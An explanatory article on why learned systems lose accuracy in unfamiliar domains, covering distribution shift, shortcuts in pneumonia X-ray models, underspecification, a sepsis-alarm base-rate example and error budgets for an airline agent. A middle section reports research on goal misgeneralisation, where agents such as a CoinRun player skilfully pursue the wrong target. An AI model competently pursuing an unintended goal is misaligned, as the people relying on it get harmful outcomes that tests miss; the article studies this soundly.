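# How learned systems generalise to unfamiliar domains, and how repeated trials and tolerance for error affect their deployment

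## What changes when a learned system enters an unfamiliar domain

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by its developers. The developers choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, then run a procedure that sets those numbers so that the formula's answers fit a collection of past cases, called the training data. The fitted formula is called the model. Examples of learned systems include spam filters, programs that read X-rays, language models that write software, and much of the software that steers driverless cars.

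Models tend to do well on new cases that resemble their training data and worse on cases that do not, so good performance in one domain is weak evidence of good performance in another. The consequences vary widely. A wrong answer that someone notices and corrects within a minute does little harm, but the same answer may kill someone if people act on it before checking it.

### What a test score assumes

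Developers usually measure a model by keeping some of their data out of training and counting the mistakes the model makes on it. For a model $f$ and $n$ test cases, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, the measured error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a mistake. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\hat{R}(f)$ is simply the share of test cases the model got wrong. What the developer wants to know is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average penalty over all the cases that the same source could ever produce.

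*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify inferring a model's expected error from its measured error. The test cases must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, but they must still link the test cases to future cases in a similar way.

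A model relies on correlations in its training data, and if the test data come from the same source, those correlations reappear there at the same strength. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) makes this point, and adds that moving models into real use is hard because the assumption of a shared source so often fails there. A bigger test set reduces the random error in the estimate for the old source but gives no information about the new one.

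New data can differ from the original data even when people try to sample the same source again. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original collection procedure. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. One explanation was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test set. Recht and colleagues thought the drop was more likely due to subtle differences in how the two sets were collected, because it was smaller for newer and more accurate models, and years of tuning to the old set should not have made it smaller.

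Medicine partly addresses this problem with external validation, which tests a system at an institution other than the one that supplied its training data. *Validation is not enough*, a paper on clinical systems after their release, discusses it alongside tests on held-out records and on later records from the same health system. All three estimate performance under conditions like those of the test, which routine care rarely preserves. A good result at one new hospital therefore gives some reassurance about the next, though that hospital is also a new source of data.

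### Domains and kinds of shift

A domain is a setting that produces its own mix of inputs and correct answers, such as one hospital, one city, or one kind of software task. A case is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. A case's appearance can mislead, because the terms refer only to its source. A very odd patient at the hospital that supplied the training data is still in-distribution, while an ordinary-looking patient somewhere else is out-of-distribution.

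Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. The standard way to sort such differences starts from the joint probability of inputs $X$ and answers $Y$, which splits in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, derives three kinds of shift from this identity by changing one factor while keeping the factor paired with it fixed.

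In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the relation between input and answer, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same after dark, but the training data held few images with night-time brightness and contrast, so training did not ensure that the model would label such images correctly.

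In label shift, how common each answer is, $P(Y)$, changes, but the distribution of inputs for a given answer, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. This pattern fits problems in which the answer causes the inputs, as an illness causes its signs. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an infection that becomes rarer through prevention, while the patients who do catch it still show the same signs.

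Concept shift, also known as concept drift, is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ while $P(X)$ stays the same, so the same input now calls for a different answer. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 on patients from before vaccination. The model would dangerously overestimate the risk once vaccines were in wide use. If vaccination is not among the model's inputs, this is concept shift, because patients with the same recorded features have become less likely to die.

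Someone who sees only the inputs may mistake label shift for covariate shift, because label shift also changes the mix of inputs. For example, fewer sick patients means fewer feverish ones. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between the two shifts subtle, but it has practical consequences. A correct probability for a given input stays correct under covariate shift but not under label shift, because by Bayes' rule $P(Y \mid X)$ depends on how common each answer is.

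How much a system loses when it is corrected for a shift also depends on the kind of shift. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer only when they are confident enough. One test used CLINC, a set of user requests, some of which fall outside the system's scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the uncorrected system's precision (the share of its answers that were right) fell to 0.753. Reweighting for the new mix brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

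Concept shift was worse. When the inputs look the same as before, only new correct answers can reveal the change. At a shift severity of 5%, recalibrating with new correct answers restored precision to 0.913, but coverage fell by roughly half. At 10%, the recalibrated system gave no answers.

### A sepsis alarm at two hospitals

Suppose hospital A builds a model that warns staff when a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The alarm has a sensitivity of 85%, so it goes off for 85 of every 100 patients who have sepsis. Its specificity is 90%, so it stays silent for 90 of every 100 patients who do not. Hospital B then installs the same alarm. Sepsis affects 10% of patients at hospital A and 3% at hospital B. The calculations below assume that the alarm's sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals.

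| Per 10,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1,000 | 300 |
| True alarms (85% of these) | 850 | 255 |
| Missed patients | 150 | 45 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,000 | 9,700 |
| False alarms (10% of these) | 900 | 970 |
| All alarms | 1,750 | 1,225 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 48.6% | 20.8% |
| All mistakes, missed and false | 1,050 | 1,015 |

With $p$ for the share of patients who have sepsis, the general formula is

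$$P(\text{sepsis} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.85\,p}{0.85\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)}$$

which gives 0.085/0.175 = 48.6% at hospital A and 0.0255/0.1225 = 20.8% at hospital B. A nurse at hospital A who answers an alarm finds sepsis about every second time. At hospital B she finds it about every fifth time.

The model has not changed, so two patients with identical records would get the same result at either hospital. An alarm also multiplies the odds of sepsis by the same amount at both, 0.85/0.10, or 8.5. But the starting odds are 1 to 9 at hospital A and only 3 to 97 at hospital B, so staff at hospital B have good reason to trust each alarm less. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal this, because hospital B has slightly fewer total mistakes per 10,000 patients, as well as fewer missed cases of sepsis.

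Prevalence varies at least as widely across real hospitals. Goh, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in sepsis early prediction and diagnosis using unstructured data*, cite a survey of 409 US hospitals in which between 1.8% and 12% of inpatients had sepsis. They calculated that 11% of the diagnostic alarms from their own model, developed at a hospital in Singapore, would be true at the low end of that range and 48% at the high end. The simulation held the model's sensitivity and specificity fixed, so it applies the same arithmetic to realistic inputs but does not test the model in those hospitals.

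Under pure label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, because both are probabilities given the true answer. This stability is also commonly taught, for example in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, which tells readers to treat both rates as inherently stable for practical purposes. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) disagree in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Most illness is a matter of degree, and a test errs most often on patients close to the cut-off. A population with less disease usually has a different spread of patients around the cut-off, so a test moved there typically loses sensitivity and gains specificity.

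In a hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each in a study of clear-cut hospital cases, but 72% and 92% in a study of the general population. If 10% of a family doctor's patients are infected, the hospital figures imply that 78% of positive results are true, while the population figures imply 50%.

Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review which found that, where specificity was associated with prevalence at all, it fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each extra percentage point of prevalence. If those figures are percentage points, the alarm's specificity at hospital B, where prevalence is seven points lower, would be between 90.7% and 93.5%, and between 22% and 29% of its alarms would be true. Any loss of sensitivity would lower that share. The base-rate calculation is therefore rough, but the share of true alarms still falls greatly after the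 correction.

In practice, hospital B would differ in more than its sepsis rate. Its patients may be older, which shifts the inputs. Its doctors may define sepsis more strictly when they record it, which changes the relation between input and answer. At hospital A, the model may have relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in the new domain. Cut-offs also do not carry over reliably. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that the score at which one model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across four US health systems, even after tuning at each site.

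### How hard a deployment is

The difficulty of deploying a learned system in a new domain depends on how much that domain differs from the training domain, how many trials provide usable feedback, and what error rate is acceptable.

The important measure of a shift is how much it increases serious mistakes, since a large statistical difference may do no harm and a small one may do a great deal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI systems could fail catastrophically, rejects the general claim that risk rises with the distance between two distributions. Changes in rare cases with serious consequences can matter even when average performance stays level. Suppose hospital B has a small transplant unit whose patients take drugs that suppress fever. They might be one patient in a hundred, and the alarm could miss most of the septic ones without any visible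 effect on its overall score.

A trial yields usable feedback only if someone finds out whether the answer was right while there is still time to use that information. At hospital B, each of the 1,225 alarms brings a nurse to a bedside, so staff discover false alarms quickly. The 45 missed patients trigger no alarm, and staff learn about them later or never, so even ten thousand patients can provide very little feedback about missed cases. If a patient gets antibiotics after an alarm and recovers, it may also be impossible to tell whether sepsis was developing.

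The acceptable error rate is the highest rate of a given kind of mistake that a system's users will accept. Each kind of mistake needs its own limit. For example, staff at hospital B might accept up to four false alarms for every true one, but only one missed case in every ten septic patients. The alarm meets the first limit, with 3.8 false alarms for every true one, but it misses too many septic patients to meet the second, as it already did at hospital A.

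The same model can be easy to deploy for one task and very hard to deploy for another, depending on whether its mistakes can be corrected. For example, a language model might get one task in five wrong when it works with an unfamiliar software library. A programmer who has it draft code can run the draft, see an error message and ask for a correction. Each mistake takes her a few minutes, and the error message helps her see what to fix. Suppose the model is instead allowed to delete customer records from a live database that has no backup, with the same shift in domain and the same error rate. People may still learn from its first mistake, but they can't recover the records it deleted.

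Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 actions by AI agents, systems that can run programs, send messages or otherwise act through tools. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and the sample counts single actions, so long coding sessions weigh heavily in it. The low share of irreversible actions may partly reflect this concentration in software, where mistakes are often easy to undo, and it is a poor guide to finance or medicine.

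Someone taking a system into a new domain first needs to understand why performance falls there, then set an acceptable error rate, and then choose a system and predict how well it will transfer. Next, they need to use repeated attempts with a check on the result, learn from feedback, and test enough to support a claimed error rate. Finally, they need to hand unfamiliar cases to a person or a safe default, release the system in stages, and decide what to do where a serious failure leaves no second attempt.

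## Why performance falls in a new domain

Learning theory gives an upper limit on a model's error in a new domain, and the terms of that limit help distinguish the causes of the drop in performance.

### A ceiling on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that choose between two answers, such as spam and not spam. Their example is a filter that learned from the email of existing users and now has to serve a new one. Write $S$ for the old domain, $T$ for the new one and $\mathcal{H}$ for the family of rules from which training picks. For every rule $h$ in that family,

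$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the rule's expected error in the new domain and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ its expected error in the old one.

The middle term measures how much the inputs differ, counting only differences that could affect how rules in the family perform. Any two spam filters in the family disagree on some fraction of the old users' email and some fraction of the new user's. The term, which is half the divergence, is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of filters. If some pair disagrees on 4% of the old email and 14% of the new, the term is at least 0.10.

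The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of errors in the two domains that any single rule in the family can achieve. If $\lambda$ is large, no rule in the family does well in both domains, and training on old data alone can't be expected to produce a good filter for the new user.

Suppose the filter gets 5% of the old email wrong, half the divergence is 0.10, and the best joint rule gets 1% wrong in each domain, so $\lambda$ is 0.02. Then 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17, and the filter will get at most 17% of the new user's email wrong.

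The proof takes three steps, each of which assumes the worst case. On the new email, the filter's error can't exceed the joint rule's error (0.01) plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate can't exceed their disagreement on the old email by more than 0.10. On the old email, they can't disagree more often than their two errors combined (0.05 + 0.01). The total is again 0.17, but the filter reaches it only if the mistakes never overlap and the filter and the joint rule are the pair whose disagreement grows most. The true error might be 5% or less. The bound therefore limits the error but predicts it poorly, and a domain with a larger divergence need not have a higher error.

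Estimating the divergence requires inputs from both domains but no correct answers. In outline, one trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and the better it succeeds, the larger the divergence. Working from samples adds a further term to the bound:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m') + \ln(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

where $m'$ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is. With a very simple family ($d = 10$), 100,000 emails from each domain and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 0.20, which would lift the ceiling from 17% to 37%. Large neural networks are so much more flexible that the term can easily pass 1, and a guarantee that the error is below 100% is worth nothing. For modern systems the bound is mostly useful as an account of what has to be small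 for transfer to work.

Unlabelled data cannot reveal $\lambda$. A new user's email might look exactly like everyone else's, even though she wants what the others call spam and rejects the rest. The divergence is then zero, but a filter that was perfect for the old users gets every one of her messages wrong, and $\lambda$ is 1 because any answer that suits them is wrong for her. Only her own labels could reveal this extreme concept shift. Ben-David and colleagues assume that users mostly agree about spam, which is reasonable for spam but is still an assumption about the new domain.

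A few labelled examples from the new domain also help in another way. If training gives weight $\alpha$ to error on new data and $1-\alpha$ to error on old data, the gap between this weighted error and the error in the new domain is at most $(1-\alpha)$ times the last two terms of the bound. With equal weights, the 0.12 in the example falls to 0.06, but the weighted error is noisier because a small set of new examples carries half the weight.

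### Shortcuts

Training lowers error in the old domain using any feature that works there, including features that fail elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used Indiana's images only for testing.

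The measure was the AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained at NIH scored 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. The network trained on both seemed far better, with 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals together, but it scored only 0.815 at Indiana.

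The 0.931 was misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the training data. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data, while NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, scores 0.861.

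Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Part of the signal came from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

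To test whether networks exploited this, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from the two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
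| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates, the hospital's identity was useless as a clue, and the score was about the same at Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the difference between the rates grew, the score at the training hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough. The 95% interval runs from 0.552 to 0.730 for the most lopsided set in the table's first row and from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. Because the intervals overlap, the experiment is strong evidence that a shortcut inflates the score at the training hospitals but weaker evidence that it makes the network worse at other hospitals. The networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse at Indiana than at the hospital where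 they were trained, though with so few cases a real drop could have gone undetected. The hospitals also differed in ways unrelated to shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, for example, a case was labelled positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

The same problem can arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different makers, and a network could tell their images apart without error. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a network could use the scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Other shortcuts hold at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could pass tests at many sites and then miss new patients in an emergency department, who have no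 tube yet and need the diagnosis most.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Removing a shortcut sometimes discards useful information. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because the marks reflected the doctors' judgement, a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse on images from the same source.

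In many other tasks, a model without the shortcut could score just as well, but nothing in training selects for it. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the same training procedure on the same data can produce many different models with equally good test scores. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), then determine which model the developer gets.

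Researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test set, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test set gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

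Every copy lost roughly 56 points, and changing the seed moved that figure by only a few points. Underspecification explains this variation between copies, but most of the loss must have come from something they shared, such as the training pictures or the design of the network.

Variation between copies of a model matters more when a customer receives just one copy. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, differing only in their random starting values, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' results varied more on these images than on the standard test set. Two copies had almost identical calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The new camera test used only 287 images, but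 the extra variation was larger than chance would easily explain.

Language models behaved similarly. The team produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. Every version's judgements correlated closely with human ratings, at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then measured how strongly each version linked professions to men or women. The correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. A company that retrains such a model with a new seed could get the same test score but release a model that behaves noticeably differently.

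### Questions the training data leave open

Someone who suspects that a system handles pixelated pictures badly can test it, because people know the correct labels. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) describes a case where the training doesn't contain the right answer. A robot learns to make coffee on a work surface that holds only mugs and ingredients, then finds a vase there when it is put to use. Breaking the vase could be bad, harmless or even desirable. The robot's training is compatible with all three because it never included a vase, and more practice on surfaces without one wouldn't settle the question.

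The vase example falls under the $\lambda$ term of the bound. Two households could want the robot to do different things in the same scene, and only information from outside the training data can distinguish the two cases.

Plaut accepts that adding vases to the training data would fix this example and that broader training is probably useful in general. He argues, however, that nobody can list every such case beforehand in a sufficiently open setting, and that situations keep arising that did not exist during training. A developer can therefore reduce the number of open questions but can't count on eliminating them.

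### Skill aimed at the wrong target

When it is unclear what a system that takes actions is aiming for, the system can fail in a way that looks quite unlike ordinary incompetence. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward.

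In the training levels, the coin always lay at the far right, against a wall. Software generated the levels and varied them widely, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route. By the end of training it collected the coin about 95% of the time, according to Plaut. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training, and the agent had learned something close to going right.

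The agent still responded to the coin to some degree. It missed the coin somewhat less often than the researchers calculated an agent would if it ignored the coin completely.

The team counted losses of skill, where the agent dies or gets stuck, separately from goal misgeneralisation, where it completes the level competently but misses the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The agent's task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it had a partner that always knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing points, even though its inputs included its own past rewards.

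The word "goal" here describes behaviour. Under the definition Shah and colleagues use, a system has misgeneralised its goal if it could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its actions fit some other task. The definition doesn't require the system to want anything or to represent a goal. Lack of skill is easier to tell apart from a wrong goal in agents than in classifiers. Langosco and colleagues note that the two are hard to separate in ordinary supervised learning. For example, it would be difficult to say whether the pneumonia networks lacked skill or had learned to detect the wrong thing.

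When a system competently pursues the wrong goal, the failure is harder to notice than a loss of skill, partly because no test from the old domain can expose it. If the coin is always on the right in the old domain, an agent that always goes right gets a perfect score however many levels the tester adds. The failure is also easy to miss in the new domain. People quickly notice a robot that freezes or falls over, but one that moves smoothly towards the wrong place looks fine to anyone who hasn't checked where it was supposed to go.

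Pursuing the wrong goal can also do more damage than acting aimlessly. In the sphere task, an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the wrong partner finished well below zero. The failure isn't always harmful, though. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin only misses the coin, so the game is poor evidence of how bad such failures can get.

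An agent can create the new domain itself by becoming more competent. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a small simulated world where trees grow back more slowly as fewer remain. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly the whole forest and then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. In a version where a cleared forest could not regrow, the agent never recovered. Small errors can have a similar effect, since each wrong action may take a system further from the situations it trained on.

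Language models show the same pattern without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with questions about the values of two unknowns before the answer. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded with a question about the value of 6. Its instructions were to give the answer once every variable was known, but all ten examples had included a question first.

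A small amount of the right variety in training can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. The original levels already varied widely in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always by the right-hand wall. In a maze version of the experiment, where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. To add the right variety, developers need to know which two features that occur together in training might later occur separately, and they are least likely to know this when the domain is unfamiliar. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly after it continued to learn in the changed levels without any reward information. In later experiments, CoinRun agents asked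 for help instead. Both approaches use information that becomes available only in the new domain.

### Models trained on nearly everything

Most of the experiments above used small models and narrow data. Today's large language models are trained on a large share of public text and code, and many are also trained on images. One could argue that no domain is unfamiliar to them any more, and that this account is therefore out of date.

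Evidence supports that view. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, an image model first trained on a much larger set of pictures. Its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 55.5% on pixelated images, a loss of about 31 points, compared with 56 for ResNet-50. Broad training also settles some questions that narrow training leaves open. For example, a language model controlling a robot would very probably have encountered in training the idea that people dislike having their vases broken.

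Broad training mainly makes fewer inputs look unfamiliar. It does not by itself supply answers that depend on local facts, such as which drugs one hospital stocks or which of two vases a family is throwing out. Including those facts in the model's input can help, because a single rule can then give different answers in different places, which lowers $\lambda$. The model still has to use the facts properly. Inputs that name the place also make the two domains easy to tell apart, so the divergence term may grow as $\lambda$ shrinks.

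Kumar and Cohen (2026) found in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* that models often fail to use local facts even when the prompt contains them. They gave DeepSeek V3, a language model from 2024, a full map of an 8×8 grid showing every wall, and asked it to plan a route between two rooms. Only 16% of its plans obeyed the rules, and none reached the goal. When the prompt also included up to 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems, the success rate rose to only 9%. The researchers then used 60 practice problems to find the first wrong step in each failed plan, and put the corrected steps into the prompt. With these corrections, 89% of plans on new problems reached the goal.

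Kumar and Cohen conjecture that models do well in mathematics and coding because the knowledge needed there is general and so available in training, unlike knowledge of where the walls are in one grid. Their experiment did not test this directly. DeepSeek V3 is also well behind current models, so its score of zero is weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. The success of 60 corrections suggests that an unfamiliar set of rules can be taught with little effort, at least where a program can check every step.

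Systems can also learn shortcuts after their broad training is over. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed target sounds such as coughing with unrelated background noise such as a vacuum cleaner, and asked systems to learn each target from one or five labelled clips. Each target had the same backgrounds in the labelled and test clips in one condition, and reshuffled backgrounds in the other. Many methods that scored similarly in the first condition did far worse in the second, by very different amounts. Large pretrained audio models had the same weakness. Their earlier training had probably included both kinds of sound, but a handful of examples can't show which of the two a label refers to. The clips were artificial mixtures. The researchers also kept the large models fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of them, so a fully adapted model might do better.

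Evidence on large general models is similar, with some reservations. Plaut cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues as finding that language models of all sizes do worse under distribution shift in many settings. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that handle both images and text on about 40,000 yes-or-no items. The images showed common objects that appeared in odd forms or had little to do with the rest of the scene. The models did notably worse on these than on ordinary images.

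The way Lin and colleagues chose the items weakens this result. They used other image-and-text models to find objects that those models matched poorly with their descriptions, then had people check the selection. Items that some models match poorly will tend to be hard for similar models too, whether or not the training data contained anything like them. Lin and colleagues report that their items barely overlap with the training data of models whose data are public, which helps, but they can't check this for the other models.

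Most developers of large models do not publish their training data, which makes it hard to tell why a model did well or badly on a supposedly new task. It may have done well because it generalised or because the task was in its training data, and it may have done badly because the domain was unfamiliar or because the task was difficult. Lin and colleagues add that for models with an open-ended vocabulary, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar domains is poorly defined because there is no fixed list of categories. A hospital that buys such a model usually can't find out whether the training data included records like its own, and even if it did, the model may have learned the wrong thing from them.

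## Setting the acceptable error rate

A system will usually make more mistakes in a new domain, so whoever deploys it has to decide beforehand how many to accept. The limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, how often it happens, and whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect.

### From costs to limits

Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to handle customer requests, and each request the agent handles saves $6 of staff time. The airline is willing to lose half of that saving to mistakes, which gives it an error budget of $3 per request. If a mistake of kind $i$ costs $c_i$ and occurs in a share $p_i$ of requests, the agent stays within budget when

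$$\sum_i p_i c_i \le 3$$

If the airline worries about three kinds of mistake and allows an average loss of $1 per request for each, the maximum acceptable error rate for each kind is $1 divided by the cost of one such mistake.

| Mistake | Cost of one | Highest acceptable rate | Per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request to the wrong department | $10 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | $200 | 0.5% | 50 |
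| Shows a customer someone else's records | $100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

The airline could split the budget differently, for example by accepting more misdirected requests in return for fewer wrong refunds. The limits would still differ enormously under any sensible split, so a single overall error rate can't replace them.

The acceptable error rate also depends on volume. At a million requests a month, the last limit allows ten disclosures. Each request would still be within the limit, but the airline might lose its customers' trust or its licence. Industries with severe accidents therefore often set the limit directly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

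A reviewer raises the error rate that the airline can accept from the agent, because some mistakes never take effect. If the budget for one kind of mistake is $b$ and the reviewer catches a share $d$ of those mistakes, the limit becomes

$$p \le \frac{b}{c\,(1-d)}$$

Suppose review costs $1.50 per request, which leaves 50 cents, half the error budget, for wrong refunds. A reviewer who catches 90% of them raises the limit from 0.5% to 2.5%. If the reviewer catches only half, the limit stays at 0.5%, so the airline pays for review but can't tolerate any more wrong refunds than before.

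The value of review therefore depends on how carefully people do it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard record of what a bank's agent may do and who approves its actions. In one tier, a person approves every material action after seeing exactly what it will affect. A bank cannot claim that tier if its approval logs show that people accept requests by reflex. In the highest tier, the agent acts without approval inside limits that software enforces.

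Rabanser and colleagues argue that human review allowed coding assistants to spread despite their mistakes. In their view, an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone.

Limits on different mistakes can also conflict. In the earlier sepsis example, hospital B's alarm met the limit on false alarms but missed too many septic patients. A lower cut-off would find more of them but also produce more false alarms. To meet both limits, a cut-off must find at least 270 of the hospital's 300 septic patients with at most 1,080 false alarms (four for every true one). That means finding 15 more patients than now with at most 110 extra false alarms. If no cut-off achieves this, the hospital has to relax a limit or find a better model.

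Costs can also determine the cut-off itself. If a needless check costs $F$, a missed case costs $M$, and a patient has probability $q$ of sepsis, an alarm is worthwhile when $qM > (1-q)F$, or

$$q > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a case is 19 times as bad as a needless check, the alarm should go off when the probability of sepsis is above 5%. This threshold works only if the model's probabilities are right in the new hospital. Probabilities learned at hospital A would generally be too high at hospital B, where sepsis is rarer.

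### What an average leaves out

Suppose one agent sends 200 of every 10,000 airline requests to the wrong department and makes no other mistakes. Another misdirects only 49 but also shows one customer someone else's records. If each misdirected request costs $10 and each disclosure costs $100,000, the first agent's mistakes cost $2,000 and the second's cost $100,490, even though the second is more accurate (99.5% against 98%). A test of 1,000 requests would have only about a 10% chance of including a disclosure, so it would usually rank the costlier agent first.

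Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average. Hsu and colleagues likewise set a minimum for each safety requirement, and an agent that falls below any of them cannot get approval, however well it performs on average.

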